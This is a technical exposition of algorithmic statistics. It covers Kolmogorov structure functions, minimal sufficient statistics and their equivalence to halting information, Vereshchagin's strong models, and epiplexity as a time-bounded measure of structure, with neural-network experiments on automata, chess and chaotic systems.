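A has 2^500,000 members and is about as complex as y, so the two-part code for x that uses A takes about 1,000,000 bits, which is K(x). B is at most twice as large as A, because fewer than 2^500,000 strings have complexity below 500,000. Specifying the position of x in B therefore takes at most one more bit than specifying it in A.

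B is also hardly more complex than A. Let N be the number of programs shorter than 500,000 bits that halt. N takes about 500,000 bits to write. Given N, an algorithm can run every program shorter than 500,000 bits until N of them have halted. Their outputs include every string and every set of complexity below 500,000, so the algorithm can use them to identify y and then list both parts of B. To logarithmic precision, A and B are therefore minimal sufficient statistics for x with the same complexity and size.

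To decide whether either of them is a denoised version of x, Vereshchagin looks at their own structure functions. A finite set can be written as a string, so one can ask how well simpler models describe it. Vereshchagin proved that adding m bits of independent noise to any string raises its structure function by m bits for α up to the complexity of the original string. Beyond that, the new curve follows its sufficiency line. Removing 500,000 bits of noise from x should therefore lower its curve by 500,000 bits.

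A meets this test because it is y in another format. At α = 400,000, the curve of x is at 1,100,000 and that of A is at 600,000. But the curve of B stays at or above 1,000,000 until α is almost 500,000.

To see why, suppose that some family of at most 2^999,999 sets includes B. If we discard every set with 2^500,001 or more members, B remains. The remaining sets have fewer than 2^1,500,000 members between them, so at least one string of 1,500,000 bits belongs to none of them. The first such string must have a complexity of at least 500,000, because B contains all simpler strings of that length. An algorithm can find this string from the family, so the family must also have a complexity of about 500,000 or more.

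The extra members of B are a catalogue of simple strings, which nobody would call part of the structure of x. Neither description length nor the amount of information distinguishes A from B, because both are minimal sufficient statistics of x, and all minimal sufficient statistics of a string carry equivalent information. Vereshchagin's own fix excludes B by requiring that a short total program compute the model from x.

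This is a weaker kind of uniqueness than the classical one. In classical statistics, one can compute the minimal sufficient statistic from any sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin wanted the algorithmic version to have the same property, and in 2010 did not know whether Kolmogorov's definition had it. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* shows that at higher precision, where the excess must stay below a fixed constant, the number of sufficient statistics is also below a constant, which is the same for every string. This limit does not apply to the comparison of A with B, which allows an excess of order log n.

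### Machines and model classes

Some compressors have no separate model. A Huffman coder sends a table of code words followed by the encoded text, but a Ziv–Lempel coder builds its rules from the text as it goes along, so its output doesn't divide into rules and data. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) uses this contrast to illustrate an observation it credits to Alan Turing, that the distinction between program and data is not fundamental. A theory that separates structure from noise has to impose the distinction by specifying what may count as a model.

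If any program can serve as the model, a universal machine U can be the model for every string, and any other model becomes part of U's input. Vitányi shows that sophistication then falls to a constant, which the theory treats as zero. For observations of the planets, the law of gravity would be part of the input and so would count as noise.

Restricting models to total functions excludes U, and no total program can replace it. Suppose a total program T could imitate every total program when given that program's number. Consider a new program that takes a number i, uses T to run program i on the input i, and adds one to the result. The new program is total, but it differs from program i on every input i, so T cannot imitate it.

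The restricted definition still has some content, because Vitányi proves that for every n, some n-bit string has a sophistication of at least n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. Going from finite sets to probability distributions and then to total functions changes sophistication by at most a logarithmic term, but adding a universal program reduces it to a constant for every string.

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans argue in *Two Problems for Sophistication* (2015) that existing definitions are still unsound and that it may be impossible to measure structure objectively. They explain the difficulties in a talk, *The problem of Sophistication*. The definitions they criticise include facticity, a variant that Adriaans himself proposed in *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (2012) to overcome the problems of earlier two-part codes.

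Definitions that take the structure directly from the shortest program can fail on some universal machines. On a typical universal machine, a program begins with the number of a simpler machine and continues with the input for that machine, so the length of the first part could serve as the measure of structure. But Bloem and colleagues describe a universal machine that encodes the number wastefully, reading it from the length of a run of zeros. A machine that normally takes 400 bits to specify would then need more zeros than the observable universe could store. K(x) changes by only a constant, because the wasteful machine can first load an efficient one, but the measure of structure becomes useless. Definitions based on K(S) or K(f), the length of the shortest program for the model, avoid this problem.

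They do not avoid the next failure, which Bloem and colleagues call underfitting. Let U_A be a program that simulates U on any input p but stops after Ackermann(p) steps. The Ackermann function grows so fast that only programs with extremely long running times reach this limit. U_A always halts, so it is a total model, and its length is fixed. For any ordinary string x, U_A can take the shortest program for x as its input, which gives a two-part code within a constant of K(x). Bloem and colleagues show that on some universal machines U_A always determines the sophistication of such strings. The landscapes, dialogue and plot twists of a television broadcast would then all count as noise.

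If the tolerance grows like log n, this result doesn't depend on the choice of machine. The description of U_A has a fixed length, which is below the tolerance for every long enough string, so no ordinary string can have more structural bits than that description. This agrees with the theorem that equates the structure function with running time, which implies that a string has much structure only if all its short programs run for an extremely long time. The objection is compatible with the theorems, but it counts heavily against the hope that the minimal model will contain an agent's concepts, because any body of concepts longer than U_A can move into the input.

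The opposite difficulty is overfitting. Bloem and colleagues show that on some universal machines, every model except a singleton carries a fixed penalty, which can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the penalty is 100 bits and the tolerance is 50. For the biased coin string, the set of strings with the right number of heads is then no longer sufficient. Only the singleton is, so the sophistication jumps from tens of bits to 469,000. Changing the machine can therefore have the same effect as changing the tolerance.

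A tolerance of several hundred bits would fix the problem in this example, and one that grows with log n eventually exceeds any fixed penalty. This works well for long strings whose curve has a sharp corner. It fails for Vereshchagin's gradual curve, where a penalty of 100 bits can move about 100,000 bits between structure and noise. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the differences it compares are too large for coding overheads to reverse. Bloem and colleagues argue that the problem is fundamental, but they call their argument informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

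The main counterargument is that the definition is robust. Bédard grants that using finite sets as models and the shortest two-part code as the criterion may look arbitrary, but argues that other choices lead to essentially the same measure. For model classes, Vitányi showed that converting a sufficient set into a distribution, or a distribution into a total function, adds only a constant to the code length, and that converting the function back into a set adds a logarithmic term. Antunes and colleagues add that effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed, also agrees with the other measures to logarithmic precision.

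This reply covers the amount of structure in strings with a sharp corner, which is a substantial result. It is weaker for other strings, because the whole curves agree only up to small shifts in both the tolerance and the number of structural bits. On the gradual curve, a shift of 20 bits in the tolerance corresponds to 20,000 bits of structure, so two model classes can agree in this sense and still give very different amounts of structure at the same tolerance. The reply doesn't address the choice between A and B, since both are finite sets. It also doesn't answer the problem of U_A, because under U_A all three classes agree that an ordinary string has almost no structure.

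Two other similarities help the three classes agree. Each class is very broad, unlike the restricted families that statisticians normally use, and each measures noise by the number of bits needed to recover x exactly. Vitányi treats this as one of many possible measures of distortion, and says that choosing a measure amounts to selecting which aspects of the data are meaningful. For example, a program that compresses music discards very high and very low frequencies because people cannot hear them. The same program would discard most of the calls in a recording of bats.

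## What information the structural part contains

Even a unique structural part would help a designer only if it contained information about the world. The main theorem on this question is discouraging. If a string has a large minimal model, that model carries the same information as the number of halting programs up to some length, and only that length depends on the string.

### A list of all simple strings

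Ω_m is the number of strings of complexity at most m. Vereshchagin and Shen show how much one can do with this number alone. If we run every program of up to m bits in parallel and list each new string that one of them prints, every string of complexity at most m eventually appears on the list. But in general we can't tell when the last one has appeared, because some programs are still running and may or may not halt.

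Anyone who knows Ω_m can stop listing the strings of complexity at most m once the list has Ω_m entries, because it is then complete. The first string missing from the list has complexity above m, so no program of m bits or fewer can print it. If Ω_m had a description much shorter than m bits, a program of fewer than m bits could use that description to print the missing string, which is a contradiction. So Ω_m is an incompressible number of about m bits.

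Completing the list also takes longer than running any halting program of slightly fewer than m bits, so any program that short still running when the list is complete will never halt. To logarithmic precision, Ω_m therefore carries the same information as the number of halting programs of up to m bits. The first k bits of Ω_m are in turn equivalent to Ω_k. Given those bits, one can run the search until fewer than about 2^(m−k) strings are missing, and by then every program of about k bits that ever halts has done so.

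We can turn the list into models by writing Ω_m as a sum of powers of two and cutting the list, in order of arrival, into blocks of those sizes. If the list had 13 entries, or 1101 in binary, the blocks would hold the first eight strings, the next four and the last one. The block that contains x is a standard description of x. The leading digits 11 and the fact that two more digits follow are enough to find the block of four, because they imply that at least 12 strings will arrive and that the block is the ninth to the twelfth. In general, specifying a block of 2^j strings takes the first m − j bits of Ω_m, and specifying the position of x in the block takes j bits. The two-part code is about m bits long, so for m = K(x) the block is a sufficient statistic.

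The first block contains more than half of the list, and specifying it takes little more than the number m. Gács and colleagues, who used a closely related construction, note that the model stays about this simple for the first 99.9% of the strings listed. The position of x in such a block is a number of nearly m bits, from which x can be found using the list. As with the program U_A, which simulates a universal machine up to a time limit, nearly all the regularities in x then count as noise.

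A string's block is small, and therefore complex, only if the string appears near the end of the list. This hardly depends on the search procedure. Two procedures may list the strings in different orders, but the logarithm of the number of strings after a given string x differs between them by at most order log m.

### Minimal models of unrelated strings

A model of x is minimal if no appreciably simpler model has a two-part code that is about as short. Let A be a minimal model of x, and let B be a minimal model of an unrelated string y. Vereshchagin pointed out that an earlier theorem he had proved with Vitányi has this consequence: if A and B have the same complexity, a program of order log n bits computes B from A, and another computes A from B. Both models are equivalent to the same halting information.

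To see why, suppose A has complexity i and 2^j members, and let m = i + j. Each member of A has complexity at most about m, because A and its position in A identify it, so they all appear on the list for m. When the search has found them all, at least about 2^j strings must still be missing from the list, since otherwise A and the number of missing strings would specify Ω_m in fewer than m bits. These strings all come after x, so the block that contains x has about 2^j members or more. Its complexity is therefore at most about i, and the code based on it is no longer than the code based on A.

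This block can be found from A with a few extra bits. Given the block's size, one can cut the list into pieces of that size and find the member of A that appears last in the list. The block is either the piece containing that member or the last complete piece before it. If A is minimal, the block cannot be appreciably simpler than A, so both have complexity about i. Because the block can be found from A and has about the same complexity, A can also be found from the block with a few extra bits. The block carries the same information as the first i bits of Ω_m, which are equivalent to Ω_i. To logarithmic precision, A therefore contains the same information as Ω_i.

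The argument holds only for minimal sufficient statistics. A random string of n bits belongs to the set of all n-bit strings with the same left half, and to the set of all those with the same right half. Both sets are sufficient statistics of complexity about n/2, but they share almost no information because the two halves are independent. Neither is minimal, since the set of all n-bit strings is much simpler and gives an equally short code for the string.

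If a picture and a genome are each a million bits long, and each has a minimal sufficient statistic of 100,000 bits, then both statistics are equivalent to Ω_100,000. A program of perhaps a few hundred bits would turn the picture's formal structure into the genome's, even if the picture shows rain and the genome is a mouse's.

Vereshchagin and Shen discuss a similar case, an old recording with dust and scratches. The minimal sufficient statistics of two different recordings may contain the same information, which they write "looks like a failure" unless the recording is of a halting count. One might hope that the statistic would instead contain the original sound and the general character of the noise, which would make sound restoration a special case of the theory.

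### Strings with a large structural part

A string determines its minimal sufficient statistic. A picture with 100,000 structural bits would therefore have to contain 100,000 bits of information about which programs halt, and there is no obvious reason why it would contain any such information.

Suppose x has complexity m and lies in a block of 2^j strings in the list. Anyone with the halting sequence, an infinite record of which programs halt, can compute Ω_m and locate the block. They then need only j bits, plus a few small numbers, to specify x. The halting sequence therefore shortens the description of x by m − j bits, which is the complexity of the block. So the number of structural bits in x is at most the information x shares with the halting sequence, again to logarithmic precision.

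Some strings do contain a great deal of such information. They are called non-stochastic, and antistochastic strings are the extreme case. An early proof by Shen that they exist also uses the first string that no small, simple set contains. For example, let u be the first million-bit string outside every set that has complexity at most 300,000 and at most 2^600,000 members. Any set that simple that contains u must have more than 2^600,000 members. The complexity of u is only about 300,000, so its randomness deficiency in such a set is at least about 300,000 bits.

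Gács and colleagues proved the best possible version of this result. Some n-bit string is not (α, β)-stochastic whenever α + β is below n by more than a multiple of log n. When α + β exceeds n by such a margin, every n-bit string is (α, β)-stochastic, because one can divide the set of all n-bit strings into 2^α groups of 2^β strings each.

Sampling from a simple distribution will almost never produce a strongly non-stochastic string. Vereshchagin and Shen extend this to any fixed randomised algorithm, including one that sometimes fails to halt. The probability that it prints an n-bit string with more than α structural bits is at most about 2^−α, up to a factor polynomial in n. The argument originates with Levin. For any string u, the sum of 2^−K(x|u) over all x is at most one. If knowing u shortens the description of x by d bits, then 2^−K(x) equals 2^−d times 2^−K(x|u). The strings for which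 u saves at least d bits therefore have a total weight, measured by 2^−K(x), of at most 2^−d. The probability that a fixed algorithm prints one of these strings is at most a constant times 2^−d. Taking u to be a halting count gives the result for non-stochastic strings.

### Data found in nature

*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) concludes that if x shares little information with the halting sequence, its structure function reaches the sufficiency line almost at once. Epstein calls such a curve flat because its height above the sufficiency line is close to zero. The minimal sufficient statistic has at most about K(K(x)) + I bits, ignoring smaller logarithmic terms, where I is the information that the halting sequence gives about x. For a million-bit string, K(K(x)) is a few tens of bits.

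Levin's argument is enough to show that this applies to data from the physical world if a short randomised program could generate them. Epstein relies on a broader assumption, Levin's Independence Postulate. According to the postulate, if one sequence can be defined by an n-bit mathematical statement and another can be located in the physical world with k bits of instructions, such as an internet address, then the two share at most n + k bits of information, plus a small constant. A short statement defines the halting sequence, so a file at a 1,000-bit address should contain little more than 1,000 bits of halting information, however long the file is. Epstein concludes that algorithmic statistics "does not study strings in the physical world".

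The postulate is a philosophical thesis, not a theorem, and Epstein notes that it conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Under that interpretation, measuring the spins of a million electrons creates a branch in which the results happen to encode a large amount of halting information at an easily described address.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi were less pessimistic about real data. They thought that a small sample from a complex process would typically be non-stochastic, and that this might be common. A conservation law that Epstein cites weighs against this view. If a program q computes the probabilities of the source, the probability that a sample contains over m bits more halting information than q does is at most about 2^−m. A complex source will therefore typically yield non-stochastic data only if the source itself contains halting information. Complexity alone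 does not guarantee this. For example, a table of a million coin tosses is complex but almost certainly contains very little halting information.

For ordinary data, then, the minimal model is tiny, and most of the content of an agent's concepts would again belong to the noise. For exotic data, the minimal model can be large, but its content is halting information. The third premise requires the theory to isolate knowledge about the world, and the unrestricted theory does not do this in either case.

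Epstein traces the problem to the freedom to use any finite set as a model, and compares it to a theory that nothing can falsify. Astrology, for example, does not rule out a tropical storm and snowfall in New York within the same hour, as meteorology does. If sets can take any form, every non-exotic string has one that fits it almost perfectly and takes very little information to describe, so a good fit provides no information about the string. By contrast, Markov chains, in which a fixed number of preceding symbols determine the odds of the next, cannot compress a string whose blocks of digits all occur equally often, even if a short program generates it. Epstein argues that a useful division into model and noise requires substantial limits on both the models and their encodings.

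Such limits may not be enough to produce interesting curves in practice. Vereshchagin and Shen report that curves of almost any shape still occur for some restricted families of sets. Epstein replies that the proofs use the halting sequence to construct x from the desired curve, so x again contains a lot of halting information. Epstein leaves open whether a different proof could show that many strings have such curves, which might avoid this problem.

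### What logarithmic precision hides

The structural part of the biased coin string is small enough to fall within the logarithmic error of these theorems, and a compact physical law might be too. For models this small, the equivalence with halting information is trivial, because any two small models are equivalent if programs of a few hundred bits count as negligible. The number of heads is still a fact about the coin. The theorems therefore allow a small amount of real structure, but they cannot distinguish it from other small pieces of information.

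*On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (Bauwens, 2018) examines the case where the two-part code may exceed K(x) only by a constant. It uses a measure of depth, k_x, based on a universal machine that is fed random bits. Over time, the chance that the machine will still print some new n-bit string falls. The depth of x is the smallest k for which one of x's shortest programs has halted by the time this chance reaches 2^−k. Bauwens proves that the minimal sufficient statistic, together with the number k_x, solves the halting problem for programs up to about k_x bits long, so halting information is present at this finer precision too.

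But the statistic can contain much more than halting information. For some fixed fraction ν, infinitely many strings x of length n have a minimal sufficient statistic of at least νn + k_x bits, although x contains only about k_x bits of halting information. This happens because specifying k_x takes a small amount of information, which logarithmic precision ignores. At constant precision, a shortest program for x determines each sufficient statistic and its length. Bauwens constructs strings whose shortest programs do not determine k_x or any number near it. These strings therefore have no sufficient statistic of about k_x bits, and their minimal one is far longer.

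This extra content is no more promising for a designer. Bauwens describes it as noise, or as information unrelated to halting. It disappears under the slightly looser definition of a "weak" sufficient statistic, which may exceed the shortest code by a margin that grows as slowly as the inverse of a tower of powers of two. The minimal weak statistic is again equivalent to an initial segment of the halting sequence.

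### Strong models

Vereshchagin's repair starts from how a string determines its standard description. A short program can find the block that contains x by reading the list until x appears. Given a string of complexity above m, the same program would never halt. Vereshchagin therefore counts only total programs, which halt on every input. The total conditional complexity CT(y|x) is the length of the shortest total program that turns x into y. It is never appreciably smaller than K(y|x) and can be much larger. A model S of x is ε-strong if CT(S|x) is at most ε, and strong if this holds for some small ε.

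In a stricter sense, two strings x and y contain the same information if short total programs turn x into y and y into x. Their structure functions then nearly coincide. A non-stochastic string and its shortest program do not contain the same information in this sense, because the shortest program has the structure function of a random string. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a short total program always turns a stochastic string into another stochastic string.

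Strong models can also be described using partitions, which are finite families of sets that do not overlap. Up to small changes, the strong models of x are the sets that contain x and belong to a simple partition.

To prove one direction, suppose S belongs to a partition of complexity ε. A program can contain a description of the partition, take any string as input, and print the member that contains that string, or the empty set if no member does. This program is total, has length about ε, and maps x to S.

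For the converse, suppose that a total program p of at most ε bits turns x into S, and let n be the length of x.

1. Run p on every string of length n. Since p is total, all these runs finish.
2. Keep each string v that belongs to the set p(v), and put two such strings in the same group if p gives the same set for both.
3. The groups do not overlap, and p and n determine them all. They form a partition of complexity at most about ε + O(log n).
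4. The group that contains x consists of the strings v in S for which p(v) = S. It is a subset of S, so it is no larger.
5. The group and S carry the same information in the strict sense. From the group, take any member and run p on it to get S. From S, keep the members of length n that p turns into S, which gives the group.

A strong model is thus close to a classical statistic, which also sorts all possible data into classes. The set of strings with 900,000 ones is a strong model of the biased coin string, because counting ones sorts all million-bit strings into classes. This repair to Kolmogorov's definition takes into account the strings that did not occur, which the original definition left out.

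Let A be a minimal sufficient statistic of x, and let B be any sufficient statistic of x. Vereshchagin and Shen report a theorem that K(A|B) is of order log n if both codes are within about log n of K(x). This answers a question that was open in 2010, whether any sufficient statistic determines the minimal one. The proof uses the list to show that B determines a standard description at least about as complex as A, and the halting information in this description includes the smaller amount that is equivalent to A. An earlier theorem by Georgij Chelnokov required B to be strong.

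If A is strong, a short total program computes A from B. Let p be the total program that turns x into A. p must map a substantial share of the members of B to A, since otherwise x would have too short a description within B. Only a few sets can each account for such a large share. A total program can therefore run p on every member of B, list the sets that occur often enough, and pick out A by its position in the list. Someone who has removed part of the noise from x can then remove the rest without going back to x.

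Requiring a model to be strong excludes at least some of the unwanted descriptions, including the rival model B in the earlier example of two minimal models. For another example, let y be an antistochastic string of a million bits with complexity 500,000, let z be a million independent coin tosses, and let x be y followed by z. The set of all strings that consist of y followed by any million bits is a strong model of x, with complexity about 500,000 and 2^1,000,000 members. The mathematician Alexey Milovanov proved that, for long enough strings of this type, no standard description of nearly the same complexity and size is strong.

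The proof relies on totality. If such a standard description were strong, the uniqueness theorem would give a short total program that computes it from y. Because a total program halts on every input, we could run it on every million-bit string and collect the first member of each resulting set. These members form a simple collection, and all of them are on the list of strings of complexity at most 1,500,000. We could enumerate that list until all of them had appeared. Only about 2^1,000,000 strings could then still be missing, because one of the collected strings is the first member of the standard description. The short program and a number of about a million bits would therefore specify Ω_1,500,000, which is a contradiction because specifying it takes 1,500,000 bits.

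Requiring total programs distinguishes the string y from the halting count but does not make y a fact about the world. If non-total programs are allowed, y is still equivalent to a halting count, because it is essentially its own minimal model.

For ordinary data, the requirement changes almost nothing. A program that ignores its input and prints a fixed set S is total, and its length is about K(S). Every very simple model is therefore strong, including the large first block of the list. A string with a flat curve still has a flat curve when only strong models are allowed. Limiting running time instead does exclude the first block.

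### Normal and strange strings

A string is normal if its strong models do about as well as its unrestricted models at every level of complexity. Vereshchagin and Shen report that for each possible structure function, some normal string has nearly that function. The error is of order √(n log n) for a string of n bits, or some multiple of 4,500 bits when n is a million. Sets of all strings with a given beginning, which are always strong models, are enough for these strings. By a further theorem, the strong minimal sufficient statistic of a normal string is itself normal, with an error of at least order √n · log n.

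Other strings are strange, because their best models are far from strong. One such string has 900,000 bits and complexity 600,000. It has a sufficient statistic of complexity 300,000 with 2^300,000 members, so half of its information appears to be noise. Among the models that a total program of up to 300,000 bits can compute from the string, the smallest with complexity 300,000 has about 2^600,000 members. Describing the string with that model takes 300,000 more bits than the shortest program. No strong model appreciably simpler than the string itself is sufficient, so the repair puts all 600,000 bits in the structural part.

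This also answers another question Vereshchagin asked in 2010, whether a string with a minimal sufficient statistic always has a strong one of about the same complexity. Strange strings can also be common outputs of their source. For suitable parameters, there is a set in which all but a fraction 2^−δ of the members are strange, so a random draw from it will almost always be strange. A larger δ makes the set somewhat more complex. But these strings have large minimal sufficient statistics, so they contain a lot of halting information, and any source that regularly produces them must contain a lot of it too.

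In 2016, Vereshchagin and Shen listed three questions about strong models as open. One concerns a statistic A that is minimal among the strong sufficient statistics of a string. They asked whether a short total program can compute A from every strong sufficient statistic B of that string, and whether one can when B is also minimal among the strong sufficient statistics. The answer to both is yes if the program need not be total.

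The remaining question is whether one can merge two strong sufficient statistics that overlap little. For example, if A fixes the first half of a random string and B fixes its middle half, both fix the second quarter. The set that fixes only that quarter is larger and simpler than A or B, it is still a strong sufficient statistic, and short total programs compute it from either one. Vereshchagin and Shen conjectured that such a common simplification always exists.

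## The split for an observer with limited computing time

The classical theory lets a program run for any length of time before it halts. Real agents have limited computing time, so the theory counts many things as simple that no real agent could recognise as simple.

The clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string. If the generator is secure, no test that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input length) can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, perhaps a few thousand bits, so under the classical theory the output contains almost no structure or noise. An agent that doesn't know the seed would have to search through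 up to 2^256 seeds to find this short description, so for that agent the output is a million bits of noise.

Semenov and colleagues describe a similar gap that involves no secret. For any computable time limit, however generous, there is a first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits can print within that limit. This string is as incompressible as coin tosses within the limit, but its complexity without a limit is only of order log n, because a program can find it by running all the shorter programs up to the limit.

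For an observer with unlimited computing power, structure can vanish along with noise. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the minimax algorithm, which works backwards from every possible end of the game, plays perfectly if it has enough time. Perfect play therefore contains little information for such an observer, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Yet the networks that the program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself have tens of millions of parameters. A turbulent fluid likewise reduces to its laws and initial state if the observer can compute the whole flow.

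### Cream in coffee

Cream poured into coffee looks simple at first, forms tendrils after a while, and looks simple again once the liquids have mixed. Entropy rises the whole time. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) looked for a quantity that rises and then falls.

Sophistication did not help them because a short randomized program can simulate the cup, so sophistication almost certainly stays low throughout. They suggested that limiting computing resources might solve both this problem and the uncomputability of sophistication, but they knew of no efficient way to approximate the resulting measure.

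They used a cruder measure instead. Their cup was a square grid that started with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the simulation swapped one random pair of neighbouring particles of different kinds. To measure structure, they averaged the grid over small squares, sorted the averages into three levels (coffee, cream and mixed), and compressed the result with gzip. The compressed size rose and then fell, and its maximum grew roughly in proportion to the grid's side length.

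A second version of the cup, in which cream particles moved independently and could share a cell, gave the same pattern, but only because averages near the border between two levels flickered from one to the other, which made the file larger. When Aaronson and colleagues used seven levels and smoothed out small deviations within each row, the hump flattened for the independent particles and remained for the interacting ones. They also proved that the blurred picture of independent particles is always simple if the squares are large enough, because the amount of cream in each square then stays close to its expected value, which depends only on the row and the time. They had no proof that the picture of interacting particles becomes complex, since gzip gives only an upper bound on complexity.

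So whether the second cup had any structure depended on the choice of blur. Aaronson and colleagues defended local averaging on the grounds that particles interact with their neighbours and that observers see large features more easily than small ones. They would still have preferred a measure that itself determines which information is random.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues replace the blur with a limit on running time. They show that this limit cannot simply be added to Koppel's definition of sophistication by comparing the two-part code with the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Every string would then have low sophistication, because a short program that runs its input for t steps and then stops could serve as the model for all of them. Bloem and colleagues used the same construction, with a far longer time limit, to argue against ordinary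 sophistication.

The new definition demands more of a model. A model P is now a program that defines a probability distribution over n-bit strings. Within T(n) steps, it must be able to draw a sample from the distribution, and also to compute the probability of any string it receives. For a random variable X, let P* be the model that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over X. If several models tie, P* is the shortest. The epiplexity S_T and the time-bounded entropy H_T are the two parts of this minimum:

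S_T(X) = |P*|,  H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

The requirement to compute probabilities rules out the program with the time limit. Treated as a distribution, that program gives each string the total weight of all the inputs that produce it, and adding up those weights would generally take far too long.

The best model of biased coin tosses contains the bias and leaves the rest as noise, as in the classical split. The two theories differ only when a regularity takes a long time to find or use.

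Another difference is that Kolmogorov's theory divides the information in one string, whereas epiplexity is defined for a random variable, which requires specifying what else the data could have been. For one fixed output of the pseudorandom generator, the best model would contain the 256-bit seed, which would count as structure. When the seed is random, storing any particular seed is useless. In machine learning, X is usually a whole dataset of independent samples, and the average is over the datasets that the same source could have produced.

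### What follows from cryptography

Let G be a generator that stretches k random bits to n bits, and let ε be the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in telling its output from coin tosses. For observers limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε < H(G) ≤ n + c  and  S(G) ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. For a secure generator nε is negligible, so the output is almost pure noise and has essentially no structure.

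The proof uses a model as a test for telling the output of G from coin tosses. Since probabilities add up to one, a model can give a probability of 2^−(n−t) or more to at most 2^(n−t) strings. A string of n coin tosses is one of these with probability at most 2^−t. The model computes probabilities quickly, so checking whether a string is one of them is fast, and the output of G must pass this check almost as rarely as coin tosses do. Adding up the cases for every t shows that no fast model can encode the output in appreciably fewer than n bits on average. The uniform distribution achieves a total of n + c bits for the program and the encoded output, so the program of the model with the smallest total has at most a constant length.

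A second theorem concerns the opposite case, data with a lot of structure. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time algorithm can invert with more than negligible probability. If they do, there are random variables on n bits whose epiplexity is at least a constant times log n. The data in the proof consist of a random string x followed by F(x), where F is a function with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A model that stores the key can predict F(x) exactly. There are so few very short models that together they can predict F(x) well for only a small share of the keys, since otherwise they could be used to tell F's outputs from random strings. So for some key, a model that stores the key predicts F(x) better than any of the very short models.

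This guarantee is weak because an amount of order log n counts as an error in the classical theorems. Finzi and colleagues call the amount very modest and far below what they estimate for some natural data. The theorem also depends on an unproven assumption, and the structure in its example is a cryptographic key, which bears little resemblance to a concept. Evidence for large amounts of structure must therefore come from experiments.

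The same assumption undermines one of the main tools of the classical theory, the rule that describing one object and then the other takes the same number of bits in either order. If f is a one-way function that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves, then f(x) is easy to predict from x, but x is hard to predict from f(x). Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a random x, the time-bounded entropies of the two orders differ by more than any fixed multiple of log n. Semenov and colleagues cite a similar result from 1993 for time-bounded complexity.

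### Estimating structure from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They count the bits needed to repeat a network's training, because counting the bits in its weights would greatly overstate the length of its shortest description.

In prequential coding, the sender encodes each training example using the current network's predictions and then trains the network on it. A receiver who starts with the same untrained network can decode each example and train in step. The message conveys both the data and the final network, so one subtracts the cost of the data under the final network:

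|P| ≈ Σ (log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)).

Here P_i is the network just before it trains on example Z_i, and P_M is the final network. The sum is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits to 2 bits per token over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once.

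This estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be an upper bound. The subtraction also relies on the symmetry rule, which fails under time limits.

Requential coding avoids both problems. A teacher network trains on real data, and a student network trains on samples from the teacher. The sender encodes each sample relative to the student, using a code whose length is close to the divergence between the two networks' predictions, so the code is short as long as those predictions stay similar. The receiver can then rebuild the student without having the teacher. The result is an explicit program with a known running time. One can vary the network's size and the length of training to look for the shortest total code within each limit on computing time.

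Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, but the two rank datasets similarly. Finzi and colleagues found requential coding 2 to 10 times slower, because the teacher must keep generating samples. *Requential Coding* (2026), which describes the method, reports 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training and about twice the memory when the two networks share an architecture.

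*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static, in-principle quantity that leaves out the resources actual learning uses. This is true of the definition, in which T limits how long P* may run but not how much computation it takes to find P*. The estimates include part of that computation, since the program they measure repeats the student's training, but they leave out the teacher's training and the search over network sizes.

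### Automata, chess, text and images

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. They estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of this data.

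| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | close to the maximum | close to zero |
| 54 | complex, with moving patterns that collide | medium | high |

An eight-bit table specifies each rule, so all three are equally simple without a time limit. The time limit separates them in a way that matches what people see in the pictures.

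A model can also learn structure from a chaotic system. In another experiment, a language model had to predict the state of the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, so far ahead that tiny initial differences would have grown by a factor of about 10^13. Knowing the initial state made almost no difference to the loss, but the model still learned the butterfly-shaped distribution of states that the system visits over time.

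Some of the structure in a trained network may be absent from the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from random tables of transition probabilities, and showed the network each table with some of its entries missing. The network learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the others from the sequence, which the generating program never has to do. Epiplexity was higher when the network needed both skills than when it was shown the whole table or none of it. This complicates the third premise, that the structural part is about the world. A bounded agent's structural part can include methods of inference as well as facts about the source, though the methods are more useful than the halting information in the classical theory.

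The chess experiment tested whether the order of the data matters. Some networks trained on records that gave the moves of a game and then the final position, while others trained on the same games with the position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and putting the position first gave higher entropy and epiplexity, though the gap vanished at small computing budgets. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two groups solved chess puzzles about equally well. The networks trained with the position first were significantly better at judging which side had the better position, a task further from their original training.

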